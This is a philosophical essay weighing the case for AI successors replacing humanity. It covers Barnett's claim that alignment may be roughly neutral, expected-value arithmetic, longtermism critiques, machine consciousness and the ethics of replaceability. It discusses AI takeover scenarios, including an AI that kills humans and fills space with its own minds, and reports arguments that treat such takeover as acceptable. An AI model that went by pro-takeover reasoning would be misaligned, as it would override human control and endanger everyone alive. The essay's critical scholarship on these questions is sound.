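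The AIs might also care less than we do about creating other conscious beings. Barnett doubts that humans would do much better, because few people are total utilitarians, and we usually bring conscious beings into existence to use them, as with animals raised for meat. Most people would also rather keep wild places natural than cover them with data centres full of happy digital minds. He expects that if humans kept control, we would spend most of our wealth on ourselves and our families. Whether the AIs working for us were conscious would then depend mainly on whether conscious workers were more efficient, and the same would be true in an AI civilisation.

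Barnett concludes that, on the total view, aligning AI may be roughly neutral and the value of delaying it is unclear. He still supports alignment for the sake of people alive now. But a delay could deprive them of wealth and longer lives, so he thinks delay would probably be bad for them if the chance of AI causing extinction or something similarly bad were below one in three. He takes this figure from the economist Chad Jones, whose results depend heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In some of Jones's models a one-in-three risk is acceptable, while in others only a much smaller risk is, unless AI also reduces death rates. Barnett thinks the case for a long delay is clear only for people who value the human species apart from the individuals in it.

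He is right that a takeover does not automatically reduce the value of the future to zero. Under Bostrom's definition, whether a takeover would be an existential catastrophe depends on what the AIs would do afterwards, since an AI civilisation that used the stars well might not have limited the potential of Earth-originating life.

But "roughly neutral" is a very precise claim when the stakes are this large. If an AI future were worth 99 per cent as much as a human one, making a takeover one percentage point less likely would be worth a delay of 100,000 years, instead of 10 million. If the AI future were worth 1 per cent more than the human one, we should try to make a takeover more likely. Barnett's uncertainty about which future is better seems reasonable, but it does not make the expected difference small. A slight change in our best guess could reverse the advice, which is a good reason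 not to rely heavily on the calculation in either direction.

### What the commenters said

One commenter replied that total utilitarians should still support alignment because it keeps our options open. If it turned out to be good for AIs with inhuman values to spread through the universe, humans could still let them. Barnett answered that this arbitrarily favours human values. He added that waiting is not neutral, since the people alive now will die and another generation will replace them anyway. Another commenter said that keeping the option is valuable only if the people in control would make reasonable choices. That seems right, so the option-value reply works only if we have some confidence in what humans would do.

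A commenter critical of Barnett's post expresses more of that confidence, arguing that the type of beings someone creates may matter much more than their number. If so, a small group of thoughtful people with a modest share of the stars could create a great deal of value, even if everyone else spent their share on luxuries. The commenter also notes that some of the richest people devote large fractions of their wealth to what they claim is altruism, and guesses that this will increase. This is weak evidence about how people would use galaxies, since altruism also includes donations to opera houses.

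A reader who broadly agreed with Barnett thought many people expect little from AI because they see intelligence as just the ability to achieve goals. On this view, joy, curiosity and friendship are separate things that humans happen to want, and an AI could be far more capable than us without any of them. The reader thought this view was probably wrong, but added that AIs might spend much more time producing than consuming, and that fear and stress might help them work. An AI civilisation could then be enormous and fully conscious, but very unpleasant to live in.

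### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Let a good future under human control have a value of 1, and a future with nothing of value in it have a value of 0. Humans have an 80 per cent chance of reaching the good future and otherwise get 0. The expected value of the human path is therefore:

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

A successor could do much better or somewhat worse. It has a 30 per cent chance of a future worth 5, a 50 per cent chance of 0, and a 20 per cent chance of a future worth minus 1, in which there is more suffering than happiness. Its expected value is:

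0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × (−1) = 1.3

The successor has the higher expected gain because one of its possible outcomes is very good, even though it has a 70 per cent chance of producing no net good, compared with 20 per cent for humans.

If the chance of the bad outcome stays at 20 per cent and the chance of the good one is *p*, the successor's expected value is 5*p* − 0.2. This equals the human path's 0.8 when *p* is 20 per cent, and the human path is better when *p* is lower.

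| Chance of the good successor future | Chance of a future worth 0 | Chance of the bad future | Successor's expected value | Better path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 20% | 1.3 | Successor |
| 25% | 55% | 20% | 1.05 | Successor |
| 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.8 | Equal |
| 15% | 65% | 20% | 0.55 | Human |
| 10% | 70% | 20% | 0.3 | Human |

Two people who agree completely about ethics and the size of the benefit could still disagree about replacement because one thinks *p* is 25 per cent and the other thinks it is 15 per cent. Neither can check their estimate against past cases, because no known civilisation has handed itself over to machines.

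### Errors that spoil the sum

Comparing the successor with today's world exaggerates the gain from replacement. A digital civilisation spread across the supercluster could have about 10²⁸ times as many people as Earth does now, but most of that difference comes from settling space, which humans who kept control could also do. In the example, the successor's gain is therefore 1.3 − 0.8 = 0.5, not 1.3. Other options may be better than either path. If humans and artificial minds could share the stars with a 50 per cent chance of a future worth 3, and otherwise get 0, sharing would have an expected value of 1.5, more than either.

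Keeping today's world as it is may not be possible. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects the idea of a "risk-free baseline" because 170,000 people die every day and other technologies would pose growing risks even without AI. Considering only existing people, he compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. If people would live another 40 years on average without it and 1,400 with it, launching increases life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below about 97 per cent (since 0.03 × 1,400 is roughly 40).

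That does not make a 97 per cent risk acceptable, because there may be a better alternative than never launching. Suppose the risk is 50 per cent now but would be 40 per cent after a year of safety work. Launching now gives an average of 700 years, while waiting gives about 820, even allowing for the roughly 1 in 40 people who would die during the year. Bostrom models such delays and finds that some waiting is often best when the initial risk is high.

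Leaving out bad outcomes can also reverse the conclusion. If the successor's good future is worth 500 instead of 5, and the bad future stays at minus 1, the successor needs only a 0.2 per cent chance of success to match the human path, which makes replacement look very attractive. But a civilisation powerful enough to create 500 units of value could probably also create 500 units of suffering. If the bad future is worth minus 500 and keeps its 20 per cent chance, the successor again needs a chance of success slightly above 20 per cent. A larger possible benefit therefore does little to help the case for replacement if the possible harm grows with it.

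Some calculations of the expected gain count the same resources twice. For example, if a fifth of a star's output goes to keeping humans in comfort, only four fifths is left for new digital minds. Adding the comfort of humans to the benefit of using the whole star for digital minds assumes 120 per cent of its output.

The remaining error is to assume that the successor will use its resources for anything of value. Bostrom's 10³⁸ is the number of minds the stars could run if all their computing power went into running minds. A successor that used a millionth of it that way would run 10³². Barnett quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks it is as realistic to picture an "automated PepsiCo" spreading through the universe to maximise profit as it is to picture our automated children making art. Barnett replies that such an AI might still be conscious and get satisfaction from its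 profits. It might, but the calculation should include the probability of that. It should also include the chance that humans waste the stars. If we expect them to waste half of what they reach, the human path in the example falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the successor needs only a 12 per cent chance of success to match it.

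## Checking whether the forecast gain can be trusted

People who call the benefits of replacement speculative may have any of four doubts in mind. The gain might not last. The evidence might be too poor to estimate it. The successor might not be conscious, in which case nobody would enjoy the gain. Or the chance of success might be too small to affect the decision. An advocate may be able to answer one of these doubts but not the others.

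### Whether the gain would last

Suppose you pay to clean a river. The benefit ends if a factory pollutes it again, or on the day the town would have cleaned it without you, because from then on your money makes no difference. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Christian Tarsney includes both kinds of event in a model of how present choices affect the far future.

In the simplest version, an action produces a gain of v a year until an event cancels it, and such events happen at a yearly rate r. The chance that none has happened by year t is e^(−rt), so the expected gain in that year is v × e^(−rt). Adding up all the years gives a total of v/r. If r is 0.001, the total is 1,000 years' worth of the gain, a millionth of what the action would produce if the gain were certain to last a billion years.

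Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would add about 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on preventing human extinction would, on his deliberately low estimate, raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by 2 in 100 trillion. If humanity then stays on Earth, the research does more good only if r is below about 0.000000012, or one cancelling event every 83 million years. If our descendants spread to other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, the gain grows as they reach more stars, and r only has to be below about 0.000135, or one event every 7,400 years.

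We don't know r, and our uncertainty about it strengthens the longtermist's case. Suppose r is equally likely to be one in a thousand or one in a million. The gain is then worth either 1,000 or a million years, an average of about 500,000. (Averaging the two rates first would wrongly give only about 2,000 years.) For the same reason, Tarsney finds that small chances of a stable future are enough. If settling space has a one-in-a-thousand chance, and r has a further one-in-a-thousand chance of being one in a million or less, the research beats the health programmes by a factor of at least 47. He concludes that the problem is serious but "not fatal" to longtermism. He adds that we should perhaps care about the next thousands or millions of years rather than billions or trillions.

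Preventing extinction is an unusually favourable case, because an extinct species does not come back. Tarsney suspects that changes to institutions or social values make a less lasting difference, since later generations can undo them or would have made them anyway. A replacement that works by changing people's values would probably have the same weakness.

The gain from replacing people with new minds might last longer, but later events could still end it in two ways. The successors could collapse or become no better than us. Or humans might have built similar minds a century later, in which case replacing people now gains only a century. This is a problem for anyone who argues, as Sutton does, that succession is inevitable, because the surer we are that successors will come anyway, the less there is to gain from bringing them forward.

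A well-designed civilisation spread over many stars might be extremely stable, but it might also face risks we cannot yet foresee. Tarsney notes that people a hundred years ago could hardly have imagined most of today's worst risks, and a more powerful civilisation may discover new ones. The chance that the successor will later collapse reduces the expected gain from replacement, but it does not reduce the loss to people who die in the transition.

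### How large the future is likely to be

David Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that longtermists overstate the value of preventing extinction by many orders of magnitude. He begins with Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, which Bostrom called conservative. It assumes that a billion people live on Earth at any time for a billion years, and that each lives for a century. Bostrom concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point was worth at least 100 million lives.

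Thorstad objects that humanity has to survive ten million centuries to reach that total. The risk of extinction must stay at roughly one or two in a million per century to give us even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving that long. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent. A seemingly tiny increase in the chance of surviving the whole billion years may therefore require an enormous reduction in risk in every century, and we have little control over most of them.

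He then recalculates the number of future lives, assuming the same risk in each century. If that risk is 20 per cent, humanity lasts four more centuries on average, so a billion lives per century gives a total of four billion. This calculation is close to the v/r sum, but uses centuries instead of years.

| Where people live | Estimate with no extinction risk | 20% risk per century | 1% risk per century | 0.1% risk per century |
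|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10⁹ | 10¹¹ | 10¹² |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁸ |

The figures for the Milky Way are still huge, but Thorstad reaches them by assuming that the population is the same size in every century, including the first. This assumption is generous, because a civilisation that lasts four more centuries will not fill a galaxy that light takes about 100,000 years to cross.

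Thorstad's remaining objection is that longtermists count how many people a place could support, when they should estimate how many are likely to live there. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in 1965, and in many countries the figure is well below two. He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which the average settles at 1.66. On that projection, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even without a catastrophe.

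He applies the same thinking to Tarsney's space settlers. If each new colony needs a thousand years to grow before it sends people to the next star, five light years away, humanity spreads at half a per cent of the speed of light instead of ten per cent. Extinction research then beats health programmes only if r is below about 0.0000145, nearly ten times lower than the earlier threshold.

Not all of these corrections count against replacement. Digital minds could copy themselves quickly, and their designers could make them want to expand, so they might come much closer than humans to filling the available space. Thorstad recognizes this and writes that people who value large digital populations may want to secure them even at the expense of future humans, but he leaves readers to judge that implication. A shrinking human population thus makes the gain from artificial successors look relatively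 larger, because the human future looks smaller. However, humans who stayed in control could create such minds too, so the projection is no reason to put digital minds in charge.

Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that the more dangerous we think the future is, the less we gain by preventing any one catastrophe, because another will probably follow. Someone who wants to replace humanity because it is doomed therefore has to explain why its successor, which would have even more powerful technology, would not be doomed too.

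Thorstad's numbers depend on risk staying high. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to him, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humans either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years. This reply is strong because even a 1 per cent chance that risk soon falls almost to zero would contribute 10¹⁴ expected lives, given Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶. That is at least a hundred times any of the corrected figures for Earth. Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so far and stay there, but to get numbers as low as his, one has to be very confident that it won't.

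### When we are clueless

We may also have no idea whether an action will make the distant future better or worse. James Lenman used this to argue against consequentialism, the view that whether an action is right depends only on its consequences. As MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* explain his argument, many actions affect who will be born, and those people's actions affect who is born after them, and so on for as long as there are people. The consequences we can foresee are a tiny fraction of the total, so we cannot tell which action has the best consequences.

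In *Cluelessness*, Hilary Greaves gives the example of stopping to help an old lady across the road. This delays both of you by a few seconds, which delays other people, and eventually some couple conceives a different child than they otherwise would have. The child's whole life is then a consequence of your stopping. We can't expect these effects to cancel out. If 10,000 independent effects each add or subtract one unit at random, the total will typically be around 100 units from zero, far more than the good of helping someone across a road.

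Greaves nevertheless thinks that this kind of cluelessness is harmless. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but not helping her might do so just as plausibly. We should give the two stories equal probability, so they cancel out in the expected value. Lenman rejects this step because the rule of treating possibilities as equally likely leads to contradictions. For example, if you know only that a book's cover is a single colour, you could give red a probability of one half (red or not red) or one tenth (red or one of nine other colours). Greaves replies that a rule can fail in some cases and still be right in others. The rule seems right here, since nobody has any reason to think that helping is more likely than not helping to lead to a dictator.

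She is much more worried by cases that meet three conditions:

1. We have some reasons to think that one option will systematically have better unforeseen consequences.
2. We have other reasons to think that the alternative will.
3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her example is giving money for bed nets that protect children from malaria. The nets save lives, which also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so we cannot just assume that the two outcomes are equally likely.

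Replacement meets all three conditions. Designers might leave out human cruelty, and digital minds might use resources far more efficiently. But fear might make workers more productive, or the successor might care about nothing worth caring about. There is no agreed way to weigh considerations about engineering against considerations about motivation.

Greaves suggests that in such cases we should perhaps use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. In the earlier invented example, the successor was the better choice only if its chance of a good future was above 20 per cent. Suppose our evidence allows any figure from 10 to 30 per cent. Greaves considers several rules for choosing. A liberal rule permits an option unless some alternative is better at every probability in the range, so it permits either path. A restrictive rule permits an option only if no alternative is better at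 any probability in the range, so it permits neither path, which makes it hard to follow when you have to do something. None of her rules makes replacement obligatory here.

A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, argues that high stakes we cannot see do not undermine ordinary judgments of expected value. This works for the case of the old lady, but for replacement it only tells us to use our best estimate, and we have no good way to make one. Greaves mentions a similar response, that each of us should settle on some probability and act on it. But then a billion lives may depend on whether someone settled on 19 or 21 per cent.

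Simon Friederich uses the philosopher David Lewis's distinction between sensitive and insensitive causation to explain which cases are worst. A cause is insensitive if it would have had the same effect in many different circumstances. Dropping a piano on someone kills them whatever the weather, whereas introducing two people at a party leads to a happy marriage only if many other things go right. Similarly, a plan to kill everyone alive would cause those deaths in many different circumstances, but its long-term benefit would depend on many other things going right. Cluelessness about the far future is therefore a much weaker reason to doubt the harm than to doubt the gain.

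Thorstad adds that we may be wrong about which factors to include. If philosophers overlooked three important factors when calculating the value of preventing extinction, a well-studied problem, they have probably overlooked others. People have studied the value of replacing humanity far less.

### Whether the successor would be conscious

Machines that traded, built and explored but felt nothing would have no welfare, so on the total view a galaxy full of them would be worth no more than an empty one. In the invented example, the successor had an expected value of 1.3, against 0.8 for the human path. If the 1.3 was calculated on the assumption that the successor is conscious, and the chance of that is 50 per cent, its expected value falls to 0.65, below the human path's 0.8. The successor would need about a 62 per cent chance of being conscious to match the human path.

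The discount makes almost no difference when the numbers are this large, because half of 10³⁸ lives is still far more than humans could live on Earth. But if all the minds share one design, probably either all of them are conscious or none are. The doubt therefore does not average out across those lives, and leaving space to these minds risks filling it with machines that experience nothing. Tarsney also questions whether we should simply multiply by the probability that artificial minds matter. Our doubt is partly about what the machines experience and partly about which kinds of mind deserve moral concern, and philosophers disagree about whether expected value is the right way to handle moral doubt.

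Researchers have no agreed test for machine consciousness. One approach is to list the features that matter according to scientific theories of human consciousness, then look for them in AI systems. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues did this in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), with a list of 14 features. They judged that no system at the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with these features.

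A list like this is only as reliable as the theories behind it. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories, published a test in *Nature* of two leading theories of consciousness, using brain recordings from 256 people. Supporters of each theory had agreed in advance what it predicted, and the results contradicted important predictions of both. AI developers have not settled the question either. Anthropic wrote in its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models that it was uncertain whether Claude might have some kind of consciousness or moral status.

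We can't settle whether a machine has experiences by talking to it. Shiller would credit a machine with experiences if its behaviour and the processes behind it resembled ours, but current language models resemble us much more in their behaviour than in those processes. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about how people feel, so they can describe a toothache convincingly whether or not they feel pain, just as an actor can.

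Developers and users also influence what AI systems output about themselves. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Jan Kulveit, 2025) describes two opposite pressures. Where nobody moderates the conversation, the AI characters that spread are those that win people's protection and resources, often by claiming to be conscious. Companies want their products to seem harmless, and often instruct them to deny being conscious. Both the claims and the denials would therefore appear whether all AI systems were conscious or none were.

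Looking inside the system may help. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Jack Lindsey planted a concept in a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. This is some evidence that a model's reports about itself can depend on what is happening inside it. But a system can report accurately on its internal state without feeling anything, as a car's dashboard does when it shows the engine's temperature.

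We shouldn't require proof that a successor is conscious, since we can't prove that other people are either. But we have good reason to be confident about other people, because they have brains like ours and came about in the same way. Octopuses are more distant relatives, but they have neurons and respond to injury in ways that no one taught them. A language model shares neither our biology nor our history, and it learned its words for pain from us. Machines may still be conscious, but a friendly and articulate successor could be the wrong choice because it isn't, and no conversation with it would reveal that.

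### Tiny chances of vast payoffs

Suppose an advocate grants all these doubts and gives replacement only a 10⁻²⁰ chance of producing Bostrom's 10³⁸ lives. The expected gain would still be 10¹⁸ lives, far more than the number of people alive today. Philosophers call it fanaticism to let a tiny chance of an enormous gain outweigh any ordinary benefit or harm.

Tarsney thinks the case for longtermism may depend on fanaticism. He proposes checking this by deleting the very best and very worst outcomes of each option, up to some small probability, and seeing how much has to be removed before the ranking changes. The advantage of extinction research over health programmes might depend on outcomes with a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less on pessimistic assumptions, or 10⁻⁸ or more on optimistic ones. An anonymous reviewer told him that the chance of a civilisation using whole stars to run digital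 minds might be as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which would make the expected value of even 10³⁸ lives negligible. Tarsney calls this overconfident but admits that the evidence does not rule it out. When two careful people can disagree about a probability by hundreds of orders of magnitude, the forecast gain depends mostly on whose estimate is used.

Refusing to be fanatical has its own problems, which the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, who defends fanaticism, illustrates with a chain of trades. Suppose you can save one person for certain, or accept a 99 per cent chance of saving ten. Most people would take the ten. They should then also take a slightly lower chance of saving a hundred, and so on. Each trade looks like an improvement, but after 4,000 of them your chance of saving anyone is less than one in 100 million billion. To avoid this, you have to refuse some trade that looks just as good as the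 one before it, or accept that a series of improvements can make things worse.

The obvious alternative, ignoring any chance at or below some threshold such as one in ten million, only makes sense if we apply the threshold to a whole way of life or a whole policy. If we applied it to each car journey separately, and each carried a one-in-ten-million chance of death, we would never wear a seat belt, even though 50,000 journeys add up to a risk of about one in 200. People will also disagree about where one policy ends and another begins. Tarsney has developed a more principled rule, under which we must follow expected value more strictly when we are very uncertain about how much good there is in the rest of the world. He thinks it probably requires us to prioritise preventing extinction when that has the higher expected value, but he calls such cases borderline.

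Replacement faces a problem whichever side of this debate is right. If we take seriously a 10⁻²⁰ chance of a wonderful successor, we also have to consider a 10⁻²⁰ chance that the successor fills the stars with suffering, or that humans would have done something even better with them. Nobody can tell which of these chances is larger. At such small probabilities, our uncertainty about whether replacement would help or harm is much greater than the effect itself, so even a convinced fanatic can't tell whether to favor it.

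Not every argument for replacement relies on tiny chances. Someone who puts the chance of a good successor at 30 per cent is making an ordinary bet, and it would be unfair to call them a fanatic. But they should justify that figure. If they reply that the stakes are so high that the exact figure doesn't matter, the charge of fanaticism is fair.

### Why developers may believe it anyway

Kulveit explains how successionism could become popular among AI developers without strong evidence for the gain. In his account, ideas spread when they are useful to the people who hold them, for example by relieving the discomfort of conflicting beliefs. Most people who build advanced AI know the argument that it could end in disaster, yet they are working to make it more powerful and want to think of themselves as good people.

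Sadness that machines may soon outdo everything humans are proud of adds to the strain, as does fear of everyone dying. People also like to be on the winning side, and they have learned from the last few centuries that technology usually makes life better. Successionism relieves all of this at once, because it treats the feared outcome as noble and its builders as heroes. Kulveit expects it to appeal most to those who work closest to the most advanced systems.

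He also describes the existing ideas and attitudes that successionism draws on. People already disgusted by human cruelty find it easier to accept our disappearance. Those who grew up admiring the civil rights movement may respond to the charge of prejudice against machines, a charge Page made against Musk. Moravec's description of machines as our children makes it sound natural for them to inherit the Earth. Kulveit acknowledges that successionism is one of the less common ways to relieve the strain. Developers can also tell themselves that the risk is low, or that it is better for responsible people like them to build the technology first.

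This is plausible, but Kulveit offers no data. He does not measure how uncomfortable developers feel, or compare those who became successionists with those who didn't. A survey could test his prediction that the view is more common among people closer to the most advanced AI, but a positive result would have other explanations too. Those people might know more about what AI can become, or people who already liked the idea might have sought out jobs close to advanced AI.

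A commenter on the essay objected that one could write much the same story about people who worry about AI safety, since it is also flattering to believe that the world is in danger and that you are among the few who can save it. The commenter added that it is bad form to explain an opponent's psychology before answering their arguments. Kulveit replied that he had overlapping concerns about the spread of beliefs in AI doom, and had notes for an essay on that too.

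He says his essay is about why these ideas may spread "irrespective of their truth value", although he believes they are false and dangerous. He is right to separate why the ideas spread from whether they are true, because explaining where a belief came from does not refute it. If a man believes his house is worth a million pounds because he badly needs the money, his need explains the belief, but the house may still be worth that much, and the way to find out is to have it valued.

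The man's need does change how much we should rely on his word. If he would have believed in the million whatever the house was worth, his confidence is not evidence of the price. Similarly, if Kulveit is right, many AI developers' expectation of a glorious successor is only weak evidence that one is likely, since they might expect one anyway. This doesn't make their arguments about persistence, consciousness and probability any better or worse, and we have to check them as we would anyone else's.

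## Weighing better future lives against existing people

Even if the forecast is right and the successors will exist, be conscious and have better lives than we do, their welfare may not make up for what existing people lose, because the gains and losses go to different individuals. Some of the most developed arguments about this come from a debate over killing farm animals.

### The pig's interest in bacon

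The essayist Leslie Stephen wrote in 1896 that "the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon," since there would be no pigs if nobody ate them. The philosopher Peter Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, calls this the replaceability argument. Replaceability is the claim that creating a new life makes up for the loss of an old one if the new life is at least as good. On this view, a farmer who painlessly kills a contented pig and raises an equally contented one in its place does no harm overall.

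The argument follows naturally from the total view, on which it doesn't matter whose welfare goes into the sum. Singer writes that, on this view, animals are like containers, and breaking one doesn't matter if its contents go into another without spilling. He warns against taking the image too seriously, because pleasure cannot exist without someone to feel it. In *Against Animal Replaceability*, Miguel notes that better ways of raising and killing animals could easily meet the conditions for replacement, which is awkward for utilitarians who want to protect animals.

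Singer points out that the argument does not help factory farms, where many animals' lives seem to be a burden to them. The argument also leads to a conclusion most meat eaters don't want. If creating happy lives is good, we should presumably fill the planet with as many as it can hold, and that could mean replacing almost all humans with a much larger number of small, happy animals, such as mice. Shiller's Resources premise applies the same reasoning to machines.

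The argument would also apply to humans with similar mental abilities. Singer imagines parents who clone each child and alter the clones so that their minds never develop beyond infancy. The clones live happily until someone painlessly kills them for their organs. The clones exist because of the demand for organs, just as pigs exist because of the demand for bacon.

But owing your existence to a practice does not give anyone a right to your life. The philosopher Stephen Clark, commenting on Singer's chapter, observes that children born into slavery owed their existence to their parents' enslavement, but this did not mean they should remain slaves. Similarly, successors may one day be glad that someone replaced existing people to make room for them, but their gratitude would not show that the replacement was permissible.

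### Why Singer treated self-aware beings differently

Singer thought the replaceability argument might work for some animals but not for people. According to *Peter Singer on why persons are irreplaceable* (Persson, 1995), Singer first suggested using the total view for beings that are conscious but not self-aware, and a "prior existence" view for self-aware beings. This second view is a person-affecting view that counts only those who already exist or will exist whatever we decide. Singer later dropped this combination. He thinks the non-identity problem defeats the prior existence view, which cannot explain what is wrong with ruining the climate for distant generations.

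He turned instead to preference utilitarianism, which holds that we should satisfy preferences as far as possible. People see themselves as existing over time and want things in the future, such as finishing a degree, having children or simply staying alive. Killing them thwarts those desires, and the birth of someone else does not fulfil them. An animal with no sense of its own future has no such desires. If someone painlessly killed it in its sleep and another animal woke up the next morning, this would thwart none of its desires.

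Another commenter, the philosopher Lori Gruen, doubted that the line between these two groups is clear, because a cow walking towards greener grass wants something that she can get only by staying alive for a few more minutes. Singer agreed that awareness of the future comes in degrees, and that killing a being is more seriously wrong the more aware of the future it is. David Sztybel objected that interests do not depend on awareness at all. We give a dog an anaesthetic before surgery even though it cannot foresee the pain, so perhaps we should also protect future happiness that an animal cannot foresee. Singer replied that dogs may well have desires about the future, but that a being without such desires seems to have no more interest in continuing to live than a merely possible being has in coming into existence.

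These disputes concern animals that are borderline cases of self-awareness. Nearly all human adults are clearly self-aware, so if Singer was right that self-aware beings are not replaceable, his view would protect the people whom successors might replace.

### Hart's objection and the moral ledger

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought Singer could not protect people in this way. Preference utilitarians already accept that other people's preferences can outweigh someone's desire to live. Hart asked why new preferences, created to replace that desire, could not outweigh it too.

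Singer replied that satisfying an existing desire is good, but creating a desire just to satisfy it usually is not. If you are thirsty, I have a reason to give you water, but I have no reason to make you thirsty just so you can drink, even if I have plenty of water. He compared creating a desire to entering a debit in a moral ledger, which satisfying the desire only cancels. On this "debit view", creating a billion successors and satisfying their desires would not make up for thwarting ours.

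Singer saw a serious problem with this. Even the happiest people die with some desires unsatisfied, so every life would be slightly bad overall, and it would follow that it would have been better if none of us had been born. To avoid this, he suggested that some things are good whether or not they satisfy anyone's preferences. He compared a universe with no sentient life to one in which several billion people enjoy love, friendship, meaningful work and great music. The second seemed obviously better to him, though he admitted it is hard to find an argument that would persuade someone who disagreed.

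Jeff McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, argues that this addition makes people replaceable again. If having children is permissible, the good things in a new life must be able to outweigh that life's own frustrated desires. But then the good things in enough new lives can also outweigh an existing person's desire to live. Suppose thwarting that desire counts as minus 1,000, and each new life adds 10 after subtracting its own frustrated desires. Killing one person to create 101 would then be an improvement. Singer could avoid this conclusion by giving desires absolute priority over all other kinds of value, but then it would be wrong to have any child who would ever be disappointed.

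McMahan also thinks the debit view is wrong about desires. We start life without any, so if satisfying a desire only brought us back to zero, nobody could be better off than a person who wanted nothing. The view fits thirst, which matters only if we are going to stay alive, but not desires that give us a reason to stay alive, such as wanting to write a novel.

In reply to the philosopher Leslie Francis, Singer conceded that larger credits can outweigh a debt in the ledger. He said his argument defeats like-for-like replacement but does not show that it is always wrong to kill one being to replace it with another that has a much better life. This leaves existing people little protection against replacement by successors, because the successors' advocates promise far better and far more numerous lives. According to McMahan, Singer has since given up preference utilitarianism for hedonistic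 utilitarianism, on which only pleasure and pain matter in themselves. If he combines it with the total view, he can no longer treat people as an exception to replaceability.

One part of McMahan's reply applies to replacement whatever we think about desires. Singer used the non-identity problem to argue that we must care about the welfare of people who might never exist. In standard cases of that problem, someone will have a child either way and chooses which one. Killing a person to make room for another differs because one of the two already exists. McMahan compares saving a 20-year-old, who will then live to 80, with creating someone who will live to 60. Both provide 60 more years of good life, but it is hard to believe that we have equally strong reasons to do each. If we don't, adding up years of life leaves out something important about the person who already exists.

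### Suboptimal Earth and Suboptimal Paradise

Philosophers have long used the idea of killing everyone to criticise negative utilitarianism, the theory that we should only minimise suffering. Painlessly killing everyone would end all suffering, so the theory seems to imply that anyone who could do it should. In *The world destruction argument* (2019), Simon Knutsson argues that traditional utilitarianism, which tells us to maximise happiness minus suffering, has much the same problem.

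In the Suboptimal Earth thought experiment, someone can kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth, and replace them with new beings, such as genetically modified animals, brains in vats or sentient machines. Total future welfare would be higher, perhaps only slightly, than if the existing beings had lived. Suboptimal Paradise is the same, except that the world is already a paradise without suffering. Traditional utilitarianism implies that the killing would be right in both cases if nothing else the killer could do would produce more welfare.

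In the paradise case, nobody is miserable, so nobody could defend killing these people as a way to end misery, as someone might defend killing everyone on Earth today. The only thing in favour of killing them is that others would be slightly happier.

Knutsson claims that these cases are at least as persuasive against traditional utilitarianism as the older cases are against negative utilitarianism, so the cases give us no reason to prefer the traditional kind. He does not say that they refute utilitarianism or that anyone should kill everyone. The philosopher Dale Jamieson described a replacement argument against utilitarianism in 1984, but Knutsson finds that academics have barely mentioned it since, while still citing the argument against negative utilitarianism.

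Theories that value more than welfare may also permit replacing existing people. Knutsson describes one on which beauty also matters and people should be courageous. This theory could apparently permit someone to kill everyone to create a happier and more beautiful world, as long as they acted courageously. Counting more things as good therefore doesn't protect existing people, because the replacement world could have more of those things too.

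### How utilitarians can reply

The most practical reply is that killing everyone would almost never have the best consequences in real life. Other people would resist, and a utilitarian usually achieves more by cooperating with people who have different values. An advanced AI used to do the killing might also malfunction and fill space with suffering. Knutsson agrees that a careful and peaceful approach to AI is probably best from a traditional utilitarian perspective.

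But he notes that negative utilitarians can say similar things. They also have reasons to cooperate, and if only humans died, wild animals would go on suffering with nobody to help them. He also questions the common view that killing everyone without replacing them is the more realistic danger. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and killing everyone with a disease would be extremely difficult. AI is one of the most feasible methods, and an AI that killed us might well spread into space and create many more sentient beings. He does not try to settle which theory is more likely to recommend killing everyone in practice, but he thinks the chances are roughly equal and that someone could one day be confident enough in an AI's values for either theory to recommend it.

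This reply gives a sensible answer today but not a very reassuring one, because it makes the wrongness of killing everyone depend on how likely the plan is to go wrong. The objection would weaken as the technology became more reliable, even though the victims would have just as much to complain about if the plan worked perfectly.

A utilitarian might also distrust the calculation. R. M. Hare argued that we usually get better results by following ordinary moral rules and developing good character than by working out the consequences of each act. A person with the right character would never kill everyone, even when the calculation seemed to favour it. This is good advice, given how easily people talk themselves into things. Knutsson replies that utilitarianism would still imply that the killing was right if it really had the best consequences. He adds that the best character may not be the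 same for everyone. If vast amounts of welfare were at stake, it might be best for at least one president or dictator to be prepared to kill everyone. And if utilitarians should ever calculate, a decision this important is an obvious time to do so.

The remaining option is to accept the conclusion. The Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö has written warmly about humans stepping down in favour of wiser, happier beings, imagining a night sky where every light is "a blissful robot". As far as Knutsson knows, Tännsjö has not endorsed killing anyone, and may have in mind a gradual, peaceful change. But a utilitarian could use the same image to make killing everyone seem more acceptable. Knutsson answers that a negative utilitarian could describe the torture that future technology may make possible, and ask why we should not step down to prevent it.

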